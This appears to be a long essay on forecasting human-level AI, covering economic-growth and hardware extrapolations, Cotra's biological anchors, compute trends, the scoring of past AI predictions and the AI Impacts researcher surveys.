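Much of the early data is little better than guesswork. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the sources behind economist Michael Kremer's well-known 1993 study of population. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the study's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also found almost no archaeological evidence that growth sped up steadily before the Industrial Revolution. A single jump around that time would explain the record at least as well as steady acceleration.

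A long reply beneath the post accepts that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, since a 50% error in the estimate for AD 1 would change the conclusion. It argues that this mostly leaves the question where it was before anyone looked at the data. A model with separate growth rates for hunting, farming and industry fits the relatively good data after 1500 badly, even though it has more adjustable numbers and so ought to fit better. Roodman's results don't depend much on the ancient figures either. When he raised or lowered them by the full margin of uncertainty, his date moved only to 2043 or 2050. That test covers errors that all point in the same direction, but not errors in how the early figures change over time.

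The economist Robin Hanson extended the idea of jumps. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes history as three periods of exponential growth. In his preferred model, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy every 909 years, and the industrial economy will double every 6.3 years once it fully takes over. Growth in each period was more than a hundred times faster than in the one before. The model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

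If the next jump is as large as the earlier ones, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date is much less certain. If the industrial period brought as much growth as the farming or hunting period did, the next period should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. Hanson had only two or three earlier transitions to learn from. In an abstract for another version of the paper, he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new period within a century, and there he gives the doubling time as days.

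Hanson also tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. One that added together four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, because it had the industrial economy overtaking the older one in 2060. With the full data, the model moved that date to 2020, which implied world growth of about 5.5% a year by then, well above the actual rate.

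Sudden jumps in growth would be hard to anticipate by watching for a smooth acceleration. In Hanson's illustration, a new growth mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate from, say, 4% to 4.24%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. So if Hanson is right, ordinary growth today is weak evidence against a dramatic change within a decade or two.

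### Kurzweil's milestones and Modis's S-curves

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) extended the argument from economics to technology in general and to biological evolution. Kurzweil's law is that each stage of progress provides better tools for the next, and that success attracts more money. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, so its progress follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat, until a new method replaces it. Computing went through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By Kurzweil's count, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by its end.

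That part of the law can be measured, but Kurzweil also claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, which nobody can check because there is no unit for a year of progress. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years. By the same calculation, the first 25 years of this century should have contained 100 years of progress. The claim seems more believable for software than for housing or air travel.

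Kurzweil's broader evidence was a chart of milestones, from the first cells to the personal computer, in which the gaps between milestones shrink steadily toward the present. Critics objected that he chose the milestones. People know far more about recent events, so they are likely to list the telephone and the computer separately while treating thousands of years of stone tools as one event. A historian in 1900 could have drawn a similar chart ending in 1900. Kurzweil responded by combining fifteen lists from different sources, which shows that he didn't simply invent the pattern. But everyone who made those lists lived in the modern era and would tend to have the same bias.

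People who accept the milestones still disagree about which curve they follow. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil rejected formulas that reach infinity at a fixed date, because matter and energy are finite. He preferred a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* treats the same kind of series as a hyperbola with a mathematical singularity. The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled his own milestones, sees an S-curve that is about to flatten.

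Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth always turns into an S-curve, and that this also applies to the chains of S-curves Kurzweil relied on. An S-curve looks exponential at first, but by the time it reaches 13% of its ceiling, an exponential with the same start is 15% higher, a difference most people would notice. Modis concludes that once a trend is large enough to matter, it can grow perhaps another 7-fold to 14-fold, which is far too little for a singularity.

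The general point is sound, and world population is a good example. But the early part of an S-curve gives very little information about where the ceiling is. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population over the last two thousand years and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, although twentieth-century data show that growth was already slowing.

His own forecasts have the same weakness. He expected the share of people using the internet outside the United States and European Union to level off at 33% within about ten years, though he allowed for a later wave of growth. The share reached roughly twice that. He also wrote that American economic growth would slow progressively from 2013, but the economy grew by about 2.4% a year over the following decade, faster than in the decade before.

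Modis also tested the milestone curve in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He noted that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none had appeared. His S-curve put the next one around 2033. However, the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 and the language models that followed could reasonably count as a milestone. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) now counts AI as one and expects the next around 2050 to 2052. Modis (2026) still expects change to slow soon. His forecasts depend on which events he includes, a criticism also made of Kurzweil's forecasts.

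### Converting brains into hardware dates

Forecasts based on computing power are easier to check because computing power has a clear unit, but it is hard to estimate how much of it a brain uses. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

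The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. By the chapter's figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and scaling by neurons would reduce the estimate to a hundredth. An earlier calculation by Moravec, described in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, scaled by neurons and gave 10 trillion.

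Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have the computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. His prediction was good for speed. A graphics card costing about $1,000 could do the required 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2018 at the low numerical precision that neural networks tolerate, and by 2025 a $2,000 card could do it at standard precision. But Moravec also estimated that the brain stores about 100 million megabytes, which is about 3,000 times the memory of the 2025 card. He had expected memory and speed to keep growing together, but memory grew more slowly on graphics cards.

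Supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005, and nothing resembling human intelligence followed. Moravec had anticipated this, writing that nobody would tie up a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when millions of real people were available, so AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. Neural networks did take off on cheap graphics cards. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines with this much power to start rivalling people by 2050, and he didn't assume that intelligence would arrive together with the hardware.

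Kurzweil used a higher estimate. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach this by 2010 and $1,000 of computing to reach it around 2023. In 2005 he lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶, arguing that a machine needs only to reproduce what each brain region does. He also estimated that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10¹⁹ calculations a second.

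The choice between these numbers hardly affects Kurzweil's date. In his formula, computing power per $1,000 reaches 10¹⁶ in 2023, 2 × 10¹⁶ less than a year later, and 10¹⁹ in about 2031, so raising the brain estimate a thousandfold delays the date by only about eight years. This is why he could say that errors in the estimate didn't matter much, but it also means that his forecast depends almost entirely on computing continuing to get cheaper at an ever faster rate.

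On Kurzweil's curve, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every 11 months by 2023, but for graphics chips it has doubled about every two to two and a half years. Supercomputers reached 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2012 or 2013, only slightly later than he forecast, partly because governments bought larger machines. His forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ operations a second was much further off. A popular $1,600 graphics card released in late 2022 delivers between 1/200 and 1/50 of that per $1,000, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

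| Threshold | Forecast | Reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁴ operations a second in a cheap machine (Moravec) | 2020s | 2018 to 2025, depending on precision |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ in a supercomputer (Kurzweil, 2001) | 2010 | 2012 or 2013 |
| 10¹⁶ for $1,000 (Kurzweil, 2005) | About 2023 | Not by December 2026 |

Chatbots that could discuss almost any subject appeared at about the time Kurzweil had given for brain-level hardware, even though $1,000 of hardware was still far below his threshold. He had written that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and that the software would probably come from copying the brain, which microscopic robots would scan from the inside by 2030. Developers instead built the chatbots by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Training takes far more computing than running the finished system, and neither man's calculation included it.

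### From running a brain to training one

In the 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how many operations it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). TAI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra put the brain's computing at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and then used several comparisons with biology, or "anchors", to estimate the operations needed for training.

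The lowest anchor is a human lifetime. A person takes about 30 years, or a billion seconds, to grow up and learn a profession, which at 10¹⁵ operations a second comes to 10²⁴ operations. The highest anchor is evolution. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries did about 10²⁵ operations a second for around a billion years, or about 10⁴¹ in total.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight and the evolution anchor 10%. Most of it, 65%, went to anchors in between, which assume the AI is a neural network that does about as much computing as a brain. Cotra used existing networks to estimate how many training examples a network of that size would need. The total computing also depends on how long the network must work on each example before it gets feedback. Predicting the next word takes a moment, but learning to run a company might take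 months per example, which would multiply the computing needed for training by millions. Another anchor used the amount of information in the human genome.

Cotra turned these amounts into dates by assuming that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would eventually reach 1% of the output of the richest country. This gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In August 2022 she moved the date to about 2040 because she had decided that AI would be transformative once it could automate AI research, which is easier than doing every job, and that training on short tasks might be enough. The change had nothing to do with the brain estimates.

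Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that this approach fails because a machine can work differently from a brain, so the brain's computing power is a poor guide to how much the machine needs. Hardware had already passed several estimates of the brain's computing power. Defenders replied that the anchors are most useful as a rough upper limit, because if evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, engineers should be able to do it with less computation. That is reasonable, although the evolution anchor is so high that it doesn't rule out much.

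The lifetime anchor is the only one developers have clearly passed. Training runs for language models reached 10²⁴ operations in 2021 or 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵. These systems were very useful but not transformative in Cotra's sense, which supports her decision to give that anchor little weight.

Training compute has grown much faster than the price of hardware has fallen. According to Epoch AI's 2025 data, the training compute of frontier models has grown 4-fold to 5-fold a year since 2010, doubling every five or six months. The largest training run Epoch AI had estimated by then, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In early 2026 it estimated that the world's stock of AI computing power was growing about 3.3-fold a year. Algorithms have also improved faster than Cotra assumed. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute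 needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months.

Training compute is an imperfect guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train the earlier and generally weaker GPT-4.5, because it had found that reinforcement learning gave better returns than a larger initial training run.

Computing gets about 30% cheaper each year, so 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute requires developers to roughly triple their spending every year or let training runs last longer. If the cost of a run tripled every year from $500 million in 2025, it would exceed the world's total output by 2037. The trend can easily last a few more years, and companies have already ordered many of the chips and much of the electricity needed for those years, but it has to slow well before 2037.

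The predicted dates depend heavily on how fast training compute grows. If it kept growing 4.5-fold a year, it would take 26 years to rise from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor, a factor of 10¹⁷, and would get there in about 2047. Nearly every assumption about the brain would then lead to a date before 2050. If growth slowed to the rate at which hardware gets cheaper, the same increase would take more than a century.

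## How past AI forecasts have scored, and why they missed

The misses by Good, Simon and Minsky are famous partly because they were so large, so they may not be typical. Several researchers have therefore collected many forecasts. They found that forecasters often place human-level AI about twenty years away, and that published forecasts are biased towards early dates. Since about 2021, though, forecasters who predicted what AI would do within the next few years have mostly underestimated its progress.

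### Ninety-five forecasts and a misread column

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses the best-known collection of AI forecasts, a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Two researchers assembled it for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if a forecaster gave it even odds. If a forecaster had dated only a somewhat weaker system or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

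The predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common, but many fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. That range included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The waiting times in the 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions could not be distinguished from non-expert ones or from past failures.

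The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column. AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached their prediction, and exactly 62 of its entries were labelled "expert authority". The label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison, which also counted Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert but not the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

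Sorting the forecasters by field gives different results. The median dates in the table come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, and the shares from Armstrong's own reanalysis, which covers all years.

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
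| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

The median dates given by AI researchers and outsiders differed by about fifty years. Optimists may be more likely to enter the field, so the gap doesn't show that the researchers knew more. After the correction, every group except "others" still favored dates 10 to 25 years away, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

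The resemblance to failed predictions also remains, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A prediction made in 1965 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date less than 47 years ahead. Any set of failed predictions will therefore contain mostly short-range predictions, whether or not the forecasters shared a bias.

The error doesn't affect the paper's discussion of whether to expect experts to be good at predicting AI. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a problem recurs and they soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Human-level AI would arrive only once, and a forecaster who names a date 20 years away can't learn from the outcome until then. Forecasters can partly make up for this by breaking the problem into smaller questions they can test themselves on, but Armstrong and Sotala found that a surprising number had relied on gut feeling.

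### Which forecasts people publish

People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it and write books about it, which can skew public predictions toward early dates. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the differences between groups' predictions as an upper limit on this bias. AGI researchers predict human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, and AI researchers predict it several decades earlier than everyone else. The bias could be much smaller if AGI researchers are optimistic because of what they know about the field. They made 13 of the 41 public predictions in the database after 2000, so they strongly influence any average.

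The way people collect forecasts can also favour early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of Kurzweil's bet with Kapor on the Turing test. An early version of the database included Kurzweil's side of the bet, as a prediction for 2029, but left out Kapor's because "not by 2029" isn't a specific date. Surveys should have less of this bias, since people answer them whether or not they have something exciting to report. The median date in public statements was less than a decade earlier than the median in surveys.

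Muehlhauser found that most of the 65 forecasts in a later version of the collection came from a few small groups. The earliest AI scientists made five, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s made 18, and 23 came from interviews that one person conducted in 2011 and 2012. Only three forecasts dated from 1971 to 1992. Most AI researchers of that period had learned from the failures of the 1960s and rarely discussed human-level AI as a near prospect, so a list of published dates hardly represents their views.

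A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of what the profession believed than Simon's or Minsky's forecasts. The most common answer, from 42%, was correct: human-level AI would take more than 50 years. Another 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 27% within 20 years. The respondents did much better overall than Simon or Minsky, though more than half were still too optimistic.

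### Do people predict AI just in time to save themselves?

According to a popular theory, people predict that the singularity will come near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. The writer Kevin Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had compared the dates when people predicted they would be able to copy their minds into computers with the years they would turn 70. She reportedly found a close match, but nobody kept the data.

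The Maes-Garreau law holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and some would fall in that ten-year window by chance. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between age and predicted wait. If the law held, older people would expect a much shorter wait than younger people.

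Fear of death therefore doesn't explain the dates people give for human-level AI. It might still influence predictions of mind copying, which would offer the forecaster a more direct way to avoid death.

### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's dates for the Turing test and the singularity are still in the future, but in 1999 he also listed many predictions for 2009 and 2019. Armstrong split the 2009 list into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. 43% of the grades were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". For the rest, the volunteers could not classify the statement.

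The 2019 list did worse. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 statements, and only about a quarter of their grades were true or weakly true, while about half were plainly false. The graders unanimously rated five statements false, most of them about virtual reality. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes. Two other predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, were wrong in 2019 but came true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic.

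Kurzweil scored his own predictions for 2009 at 102 out of 108 on one count and 127 out of 147 on another. Much of the variation in scores comes from how the predictions are worded. A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, which reports a grading of the 2009 predictions, points out that charitable readers will accept a vague prediction that stricter readers reject. Misreadings also lower his score, because most claims wrongly attributed to him would be false. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* is harsher, complaining that many of the predictions have so many loopholes that hardly anything could prove them wrong.

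A score of 43% is respectable for specific predictions made ten years ahead, since most of the specific claims someone could have made about 2009 would have been false. The score supports Kurzweil's assumption that computers would keep improving quickly. It is much weaker evidence about when a machine will match people, because that doesn't depend on hardware alone.

### Why forecasts came too early

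Many forecasters assumed that hardware alone would be enough for AI. All three published forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish work that needs only "grind", meaning effort and money, from work that needs a new insight. People predict grind fairly well, but a hardware forecast assumes that AI needs nothing else.

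Insight is much harder to predict. MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* describes an early 1920s lecture in which the mathematician David Hilbert guessed when three problems would be solved. He thought that everyone in the audience would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and nobody would see a proof that √2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Hilbert had the order backwards, as mathematicians solved the third problem within about ten years and proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, while the Riemann hypothesis remains unproven.

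There is good evidence that some forecasts missed because they assumed enough computing power would produce AI comparable to the human brain. Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, and no such AI appeared. This doesn't explain why Good's forecast for 1978 missed, since he based it on an argument about evolution. The forecasters who relied on hardware were partly right, because neural networks did need enormous computing power once people knew how to use it.

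Another mistake was to infer general ability from a first success. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described how a program solves a simple version of a problem, its makers announce that the rest will follow, and then the method fails on anything harder. One reason is that the number of possibilities grows so quickly that a method that solves a small puzzle may be useless for a slightly larger one. A chess position typically allows about 30 moves, so a program that checks every line of play has to examine about 30 times as many positions for each further move it looks ahead.

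Chess is also the best-documented case of the mistake. Many early AI researchers believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding intelligence in general. As late as 1976, Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of an ultraintelligent machine. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. Machine translation also fell short of early hopes. In 1966, an American advisory committee found that machines still could not translate general scientific text and would not be able to soon, and the government cancelled its funding.

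This is probably the best explanation for the failures of the 1960s, and Dreyfus offered it before they were obvious. Muehlhauser reviewed Dreyfus's 1965 report and judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus also concluded that nobody could then work directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think about machines that weren't digital. Although he criticized the methods of 1965 well, he was a poor guide to what could replace them, since today's AI runs on digital computers.

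Forecasters also misjudged which abilities were difficult. Much of what people consider hard, such as algebra, is easier for computers than things a small child does without thinking, such as recognizing a cup and picking it up. This is known as Moravec's paradox. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming abstractions. Computers could already do calculations that people needed years of training to do, so ordinary conversation didn't look especially hard.

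Forecasters still have trouble predicting progress in robotics. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 by Katja Grace of AI Impacts expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, and a similar group surveyed in 2022 said 2027. However, the paradox can't explain Simon's miss, because he already expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work.

Forecasters disagree partly because they define human-level AI differently. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) gives the example of an interviewer who asked several researchers when AI would be roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took this to mean a system that processes information on the same principles as a person, even if its abilities differ. Nils Nilsson took it to mean one that could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. A database would list their dates together, although the dates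 refer to different events. But no reasonable definition makes Simon right about 1980, so differing definitions explain the scatter in the forecasts better than they explain why the forecasts came too early.

The effect of rewards for bold claims is harder to assess, because few people admit to being influenced by them. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, admitted it in *Fortune* in 1982, saying that when money was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". This is good evidence about what researchers promised in public, but it doesn't show that they privately expected later dates. Some senior researchers warned against inflated expectations. At a 1984 panel, near the height of a commercial boom in AI, they coined the term "AI winter" for the collapse that could follow.

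The heads of AI companies have a similar motive to exaggerate today, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* counts them among the people who have been most right about recent progress, even if somewhat too optimistic. Their motive is a reason to look for other evidence, which has often supported them in the past few years.

### Forecasts that came too late

In 1989 the chess master David Levy asked participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. Of the 43 answers listed in MIRI's article, one was correct (1997), 13 were too early and 29 were too late, including one "never". Eleven people named 2010 or later. The participants knew the field well, and chess programs had been improving steadily for two decades. Kurzweil extended that trend and got almost exactly the right year.

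Forecasters also underestimated progress in language models. In 2021 the best model solved about 7% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts, which predicted a score of 52% by 2025. The prediction astonished him, and he wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50%. A Google model reached 50.3% in mid-2022, about three years early. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the first year's results were at the far upper end of what the forecasters had considered possible. Progress was slower than they had expected only on a benchmark of robustness, which tests whether small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a model.

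A larger test came from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were subject experts and the others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
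| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four tests aren't independent, since better language models were behind all of them. The participants also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, so pessimism about technology alone doesn't explain their misses on AI. The superforecasters' median was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' median was 60 times. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended current trends, and thinking hard about why a trend might break can easily produce a worse forecast than extending it.

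Grace's surveys contain similar errors. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared the experts' dates for 32 milestones with what AI had done by 2023. The 2016 group did well, with six milestones earlier than expected and six later. The 2022 group was too late on nine milestones and too early on none, but all its dates were 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet be overdue in 2023.

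A fairer measure is how many milestones arrived when the experts had given them less than a 10% chance. Eight of the nine did, compared with the three or so expected among 32 milestones. Some of the errors were about things AI had already done. The experts expected AI to win at top-level poker in 2027, although a program had beaten leading professionals in 2019. They also expected five other tasks to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT could do them three months after the survey closed.

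Alexander suspects that many people give a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. If AI first manages a moderately hard task in 2023, someone who always says "about six years" for such tasks would have been nearly right in 2016 and wrong in 2022. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical expected date moved three years later, about half the shift we would expect if everyone answered this way. The habit of placing human-level AI twenty years away could have the same cause, which would make forecasts too early when progress is slow and too late when it is fast.

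Mathematics produced the largest misses. In 2016, experts expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, while experts in 2022 expected it in 2037. Even informed judgements from 2025 were soon out of date. Shortly before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that language models struggled with proofs because their training relied on problems with short answers, and that all AI systems lacked creativity. Experimental models then reached gold-medal level with written proofs. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* remained cautious because none had solved the hardest problem.

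Epoch AI's description of the models available before the Olympiad was fair, but it would have been wrong to assume that their weaknesses would last. Experimental models were writing proofs of gold-medal standard that July.

People who already expected fast progress have also revised their forecasts upwards. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. The forecast can't be scored as a miss yet, because METR's estimate is still below 24 hours and its margin of error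 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, similarly reports that two successive generations of models exceeded expectations.

Not every recent forecast has been too low. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI progress tournament* (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, done just before the run of surprises began. It found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

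### Does past failure count against current forecasts?

Sceptics often argue that since the 1950s people have predicted human-level AI within a generation and have always been wrong, so current predictions that it will arrive within a few years are probably wrong too. This argument holds only if earlier forecasters mostly predicted dates that were too early, today's forecasts resemble theirs, and no new evidence is strong enough to outweigh that record.

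The AI field hasn't promised human-level AI in every decade, though some well-known people in it have. By Muehlhauser's account, the great optimism about human-level AI lasted from 1956 to about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders.

The failed forecasts are also limited evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Until it does, every forecast date that passes will have been too early, whether it arrives in 2028 or 2228, so the failures alone can't help anyone choose between those dates. They do show that the forecasters' methods were unreliable, which is a good reason to give little weight to new forecasts that use the same methods.

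Giving a forecast less weight means relying more on some other estimate, which may be earlier or later. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate for events that have never happened. After n years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). People have been trying to build AI for about 70 years, so the rule gives them a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, of succeeding in the next ten.

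If a forecaster puts the chance at 50%, averaging that with the rule's 12% lowers it to 31%. A forecast of 2% would rise to 7%. The 12% deserves little weight, because the rule ignores everything known about AI except that it hasn't reached human level. But the example shows that distrust of forecasts raises the estimates of confident sceptics as well as lowering those of confident believers. Alexander warns that people tend to apply their doubts only in the direction that suits what they already thought.

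The base rate also depends on which forecasts one counts. Forecasts from the 1960s put human-level AI much too early, while forecasts since 2021 about the next few years mostly put advances too late. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Matthews recalls thinking that acquaintances who staked their careers on AI were making a bad bet, but it paid off very well. His account is a useful corrective to the early failures, but the people he names became prominent because their bet succeeded. A broader record of long-range forecasting would help, but *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that past forecasts of ten years or more were often too imprecise to score.

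Defenders of short timelines reply that forecasters now have a different kind of evidence. Simon and Minsky had only a few narrow programs to go on, while today's forecasters have years of measurements and can watch general-purpose systems write software and prove theorems. They also learn within months whether they were right about the next model, feedback that Simon's generation lacked.

This difference mostly helps with short-range forecasts. Nobody has yet had feedback on a predicted date for human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so a good record of predicting benchmarks a year ahead doesn't show whose forecasts for 2040 to trust.

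Chess is an awkward precedent for the defenders, because it too had a steady, well-measured trend, which correctly predicted when machines would beat the champion but not when they would understand a newspaper. Progress is broader now, with the same models improving at mathematics, programming and conversation together. That makes another false first step less likely, but it doesn't show that the same methods will fix the remaining weaknesses, such as poor judgement about which research to pursue. In the Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra wrote that for the first time no solid trend ruled out the full automation of AI research in the near future, though she still gave it only about a 10% chance of happening in 2026.

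## Surveys of experts and forecasts by forecasting groups

Most groups of AI researchers and forecasters expect human-level AI sooner than they did in 2022, but their estimates still range from 2027 into the next century. Much of the spread comes from who answers and how the question is worded.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes to people who have published at top AI research venues. The main question is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that nothing seriously disrupts science. Some randomly chosen respondents answer a question about every occupation instead.

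| Round | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent gives three dates or three probabilities, and Grace's team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers. The dates in the table are when the average of these curves reaches 50%. Individuals disagreed widely, so the average describes few of them well. In 2023, the average probability that machines would beat people at every task by 2027 was 10%.

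The survey by Grace's team had a response rate of 15%, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares with 4% for a similar survey of AI researchers. The team paid respondents and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, to give people with strong views on AI risk less reason to take part. It also looked up details of people who didn't reply and found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to answer. Those who did answer expected human-level AI earlier than other respondents, so a representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

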